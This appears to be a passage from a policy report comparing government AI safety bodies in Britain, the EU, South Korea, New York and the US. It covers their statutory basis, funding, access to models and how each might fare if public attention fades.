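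The new majority will still need at least four Republicans to pass most bills in the Senate, where they require 60 votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of each house, which means about 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in the Senate. Obernolte's bill is modest enough that Trump might sign it, and Trump's science adviser has said that the center needs more resources. A bill that added penalties and compulsory audits would be less likely to become law.

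AI should have no trouble getting on the new Congress's agenda. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined the two subjects, so many of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models. The law firm expects Congress to take up data centers, workers' welfare and civil rights as well as model safety. Lau and colleagues add that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House committee on AI because they want to keep their share of the subject. Such a dispute could easily take up the first months of 2027, when a small bill about a small testing office would have its best chance.

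## The British, European, Korean and New York bodies compared

Each of the main AI safety bodies outside the American federal government has an advantage that CAISI lacks. Britain's AISI has far more money, the EU AI Office can fine developers, South Korea's institute is already established in law, and New York's new office can charge fees to the companies it oversees. None has all four advantages, so a lull in public attention would probably damage each in a different way.

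### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI has no statutory basis. It was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when it received its current funding in 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

Burnham abolished that ministry when he became prime minister. On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI and responsibility for AI strategy would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. He did not need a vote in Parliament to do this. At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of the old department.

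The reorganisation had drawbacks. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million to set up and much more in lost productivity. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that random reorganisations make civil servants leave. The risk is greater for AISI than for most of the civil service, because many of its staff could earn more at an AI company.

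The move also brought AISI closer to the prime minister, though it already had good access. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course". Two months later AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). 10 Downing Street reported that he asked them to publish the letter. AISI has therefore kept its access since Leung stepped down as adviser, but no law obliges a future prime minister to read or answer its letters.

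AISI's funding is easy to overstate because press reports such as Mint's *AI oversight* often mention a grant of £240 million alongside an annual budget of £66 million. The £240 million is the total of four annual budgets. A table that DSIT (2025) published in October 2025 gives AISI £66 million for the year to March 2026 and then £60 million a year until March 2030, a cut of 9% in cash. If prices rose by 2% a year, the last £60 million would buy what £55 million bought in 2025. The department said the money would "maintain current operations", but it called its figures a guide and reserved the right to move money away from work that did not deliver what it expected.

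In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the wider package of AI spending to alarm over security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that extra money for a separate institute on AI and the economy will last three years, but gives no period for AISI's. Spread over three years, the £120 million would raise AISI's budget to about £100 million a year. Spread over six, it would raise the budget to about £80 million a year until the existing plan ends in March 2030. CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's budget even without the new money, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

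The technology trade body techUK had asked for more AISI funding before the Budget and called the increase "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026). This is only weak evidence that developers would defend AISI, because taxpayers provide the money.

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* report republished by The Indian Express. They came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and Mint reports that many took a pay cut. The newspaper watched four of them use thousands of automated prompts to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports the gaps to developers so they can fix them.

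AISI's access to unreleased models is less secure than its funding. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain could examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

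That was in doubt within weeks, when the *Financial Times* reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from such models. The test of Astra suggests the block was partial or brief. By 12 October AISI was testing new American models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's access therefore depends on a foreign government as well as the developers' goodwill.

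### Proposals to give AISI a legal basis

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. Several groups have suggested what a law should do with AISI. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommended an independent research body at arm's length from ministers, with no regulatory powers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed making AISI the regulator and having it enforce a ban on developing AI that is smarter than people.

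Two parliamentary committees called for a statutory regulator in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a single independent body that could punish AI companies, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The Commons business committee asked for a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to pause risky training and ban a model's release. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk to accept, and the regulator would enforce their decisions.

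The business committee's plan would keep testing separate from enforcement, as the US does by housing CAISI in NIST. The regulator would also need AISI's work, which would give AISI an important user inside government. But ministers could still close AISI if the new law covered only the regulator. The law would protect AISI better if it required the regulator to obtain independent tests before certain decisions and required ministers to fund those tests.

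The government has not accepted any of these plans. In a letter to the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

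### The EU AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, several months before the AI Act became law. The Act then gave the Commission the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models and required it to entrust that work to the office. But the Act treats every mention of the AI Office as a mention of the Commission, and it leaves the Commission free to organise itself. The powers therefore have a much firmer legal basis than the office itself.

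Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

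The Commission does not have to use any of these powers. Under the Act, it "may" request information, evaluate a model or impose a fine. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which would make inaction harder to hide, but the Commission still decides how to respond.

The Commission could, on its own authority, rename the AI Office, merge it with another unit or move its testers to different work. It could also raise the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected. It could not cancel developers' duties or give up its supervisory role without a new law, which Parliament and the governments would both have to approve.

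The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Only some of them work on safety, because the office also promotes European AI research, robotics and the use of AI by industry. If the Commission lost interest in safety, it could move safety staff to this other work without reducing the total.

The EU budget funds the office. The Commission's administrative budget pays its staff, and the Digital Europe Programme, which funds technology across the EU, pays for much of its project work. In 2025 the office offered outside specialists about €9 million in contracts to help it assess dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Digital Europe ends in December 2027 with the EU's current seven-year budget. The Commission has proposed folding it into a much larger competitiveness fund for 2028 to 2034, where safety testing would compete for money with subsidies for industry.

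The European AI Office does not charge developers for supervising their general-purpose models, whereas large online platforms pay a levy under the Digital Services Act. The office also lacks a national security mission, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. Its best protection is that it enforces a law companies must obey to sell in a market of about 450 million people.

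### South Korea's safety institute

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government laboratory. The government planned to give it about 30 staff by the end of 2025. The AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, gave the institute a statutory basis.

Article 12 of the Act lists the institute's tasks, which include analysing risks, developing ways to test AI and working with foreign institutes. But it says only that the science minister "may" operate such an institute and that the government "may" fund it within the limits of the budget. A minister could close the institute or leave it with five employees without breaking the law. Article 12 is weaker than the American pandemic office's statute, which at least required the office to exist.

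The science ministry enforces the Act. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must assess and reduce the risks and report to the ministry, which can investigate suspected violations and order companies to stop. Anyone who ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the ministry promised companies at least a year without fines after the Act came into force. A fine this small gives a foreign developer little reason to care what the institute finds, although an order to stop a service in South Korea could cost much more.

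The institute can help companies meet these duties, so they may come to rely on its advice. But so far, few models are large enough for the strictest duties to apply. The institute also has no fee income or security mission, so it depends mainly on the ministry and the laboratory that houses it.

### New York's office

New York's RAISE Act did not create an AI office when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that placed a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The Act's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

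Assessments on these large developers will pay for the office. The Act sets no fixed scale of charges, so the department must work out each company's share of the running costs. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight developers paid equal shares, each would owe $1.25 million, or 0.25% of revenue for the smallest company the law could cover. A developer is very unlikely to leave New York over a bill that size, so the office should have little reason to fear losing a payer.

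Legislators will still decide how much the office can spend, because New York's constitution lets money leave the state treasury only under an appropriation. They have also used assessments that the same department collects from insurers to pay for other agencies' programmes, and insurers sued over the practice. If they did the same with the AI levy, developers would keep paying while the office shrank.

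The office can write rules, receives reports of serious incidents and must publish an annual report. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers need the office only because they must file a statement with it before they can operate in the state. This creates weaker reliance than a useful test does, and most developers would probably be glad to see the requirement dropped.

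### The five bodies side by side

The table shows CAISI as it stands in December 2026, leaving out changes proposed in bills in Congress. Funding counts as multi-year only if a government has planned or approved it for more than one year.

| Body | Basis in statute | Multi-year money | Industry fees | National security mission | Services industry relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | None | Planned to March 2030; ministers can change it | None | Yes | Voluntary tests of unreleased models |
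| EU AI Office | Powers and tasks in the AI Act; the Commission controls the organisation | EU budget to December 2027 | None | No | Guidance on how to obey the Act |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | Named in the AI Basic Act; running it is optional | None | None | No | Advice and research; little reliance so far |
| New York's AI office | RAISE Act | None | Assessment on large developers | No | Registration, which the law requires |
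| CAISI (United States) | None | Only a two-year loan | None | Yes | Voluntary tests of unreleased models |

The two bodies with a security mission are also the two without a statute. This may be partly a coincidence, but governments can set up a team of testers quickly by executive decision, and companies cooperate on security without being forced to. AISI's partnerships with defence scientists and the Home Office, for example, needed no new law.

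Some of the protections differ more than they appear to in the table. The EU's statute gives the Commission large powers, while South Korea's gives its institute a list of tasks. AISI has funding planned for several years, but the department that planned it no longer exists.

### The same five-year lull for each

This comparison assumes that public interest in AI safety fades from January 2028 to December 2032, with no serious incident, a new government in each place and tighter budgets. Changes of government are plausible in those years. The United States will have a new president in January 2029, Britain must hold an election by August 2029, and a new European Commission should take office around the end of that year. South Korea will elect a president in 2030, and New York will elect a governor. The judgements below are inferences from each body's design and from past events, not forecasts.

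**AISI would probably lose early access to models first.** Its budget is planned until March 2030, but developers can stop cooperating at any time. They gain less from a government test when customers and journalists have stopped asking about safety, and a bad result would still embarrass them. The best evidence for this is that access faltered in 2026, even though public concern was high and Burnham's government wanted the tests. However, the cause was unusual, a block by the Trump administration, so it may be a poor guide to how developers behave when nobody is paying attention. Developers also get free expertise from AISI, so they might keep cooperating. If they stopped, AISI could still test models after release, but its warnings would come too late to change the models.

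AISI's funding would be less secure after the election. A new government would have to set a budget for the years after March 2030, and it could shrink AISI or merge it into another team as easily as Burnham moved it. The £120 million might make this worse, because if AISI used it to hire permanent staff and ministers did not renew it, AISI would have to dismiss people whom developers would be happy to recruit.

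**The EU AI Office would probably lose its technical staff first.** The office has hired technology specialists on fixed-term contracts, which EU staff rules generally limit to six years. People who joined in 2024 would have to leave in 2030, just after a new Commission had set its priorities, unless they won permanent posts. The AI Act would still be in force, but the office would have fewer people who could tell whether a developer's safety report was accurate.

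The Commission can be slow to punish companies even when it has public support. It opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and did not impose a fine until December 2025. With fewer specialists and less attention, a case against an AI developer could easily take longer. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the office's powers and resources by August 2028. This deadline is useful to the office's supporters, but the Commission will be reviewing its own office, and the outgoing commissioners may leave any expensive recommendation to their successors.

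**South Korea's institute would probably lose its funding first.** The Act promises no minimum budget, and public research funding has been cut suddenly before. In 2024 the government of President Yoon Suk Yeol cut research spending by about 15%, the first reduction in more than 30 years, and government laboratories were among those that lost money. Later budgets reversed the cut after strong protests from scientists, but an institute with about 30 people would add very little to any such protest. Its host laboratory could keep it open by giving its researchers paid projects on other subjects, but the institute would then drift from its mission while its name stayed in the Act.

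A new president might also reorganise the ministry responsible. South Korea merged its science and education ministries in 2008, separated them in 2013 and renamed the science ministry again in 2017. Even as an optional statute, Article 12 would make the institute somewhat harder to forget during a reorganisation.

**New York's office could lose the law it enforces.** Its assessments should keep bringing in money when public attention fades, but Congress can override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1, after governors, state attorneys general and children's groups objected. If a similar ban came up when the public was paying less attention, fewer people might object, while developers would still want to avoid different rules in every state. In December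 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

This judgement is less certain than the others, because the office has no record yet. Democrats are also unlikely to give up state laws without a federal replacement while they control Congress. If the RAISE Act survived, the office's staff would be the next weak point. The Act requires an annual report, which a few people could produce from the companies' own documents without checking them.

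If public attention faded, CAISI would probably lose a third of its budget first. In 2026 that third came from the two-year loan, which legislators would have less reason to replace. The center could also go without a permanent director, as it did even at the peak of public concern.

These failures might be linked. Most frontier developers are American, and in 2026 one decision in Washington interrupted AISI's access to their models. A future administration could do that again while also supporting a ban on state laws and leaving CAISI without a director, which would weaken three of the five bodies at once. The EU AI Office would be less exposed, because it can legally demand access from any company that sells a model in Europe. The United States could still press the Commission not to use those powers, for example by threatening tariffs, and the Commission would find it easier to give in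 if few Europeans were paying attention.
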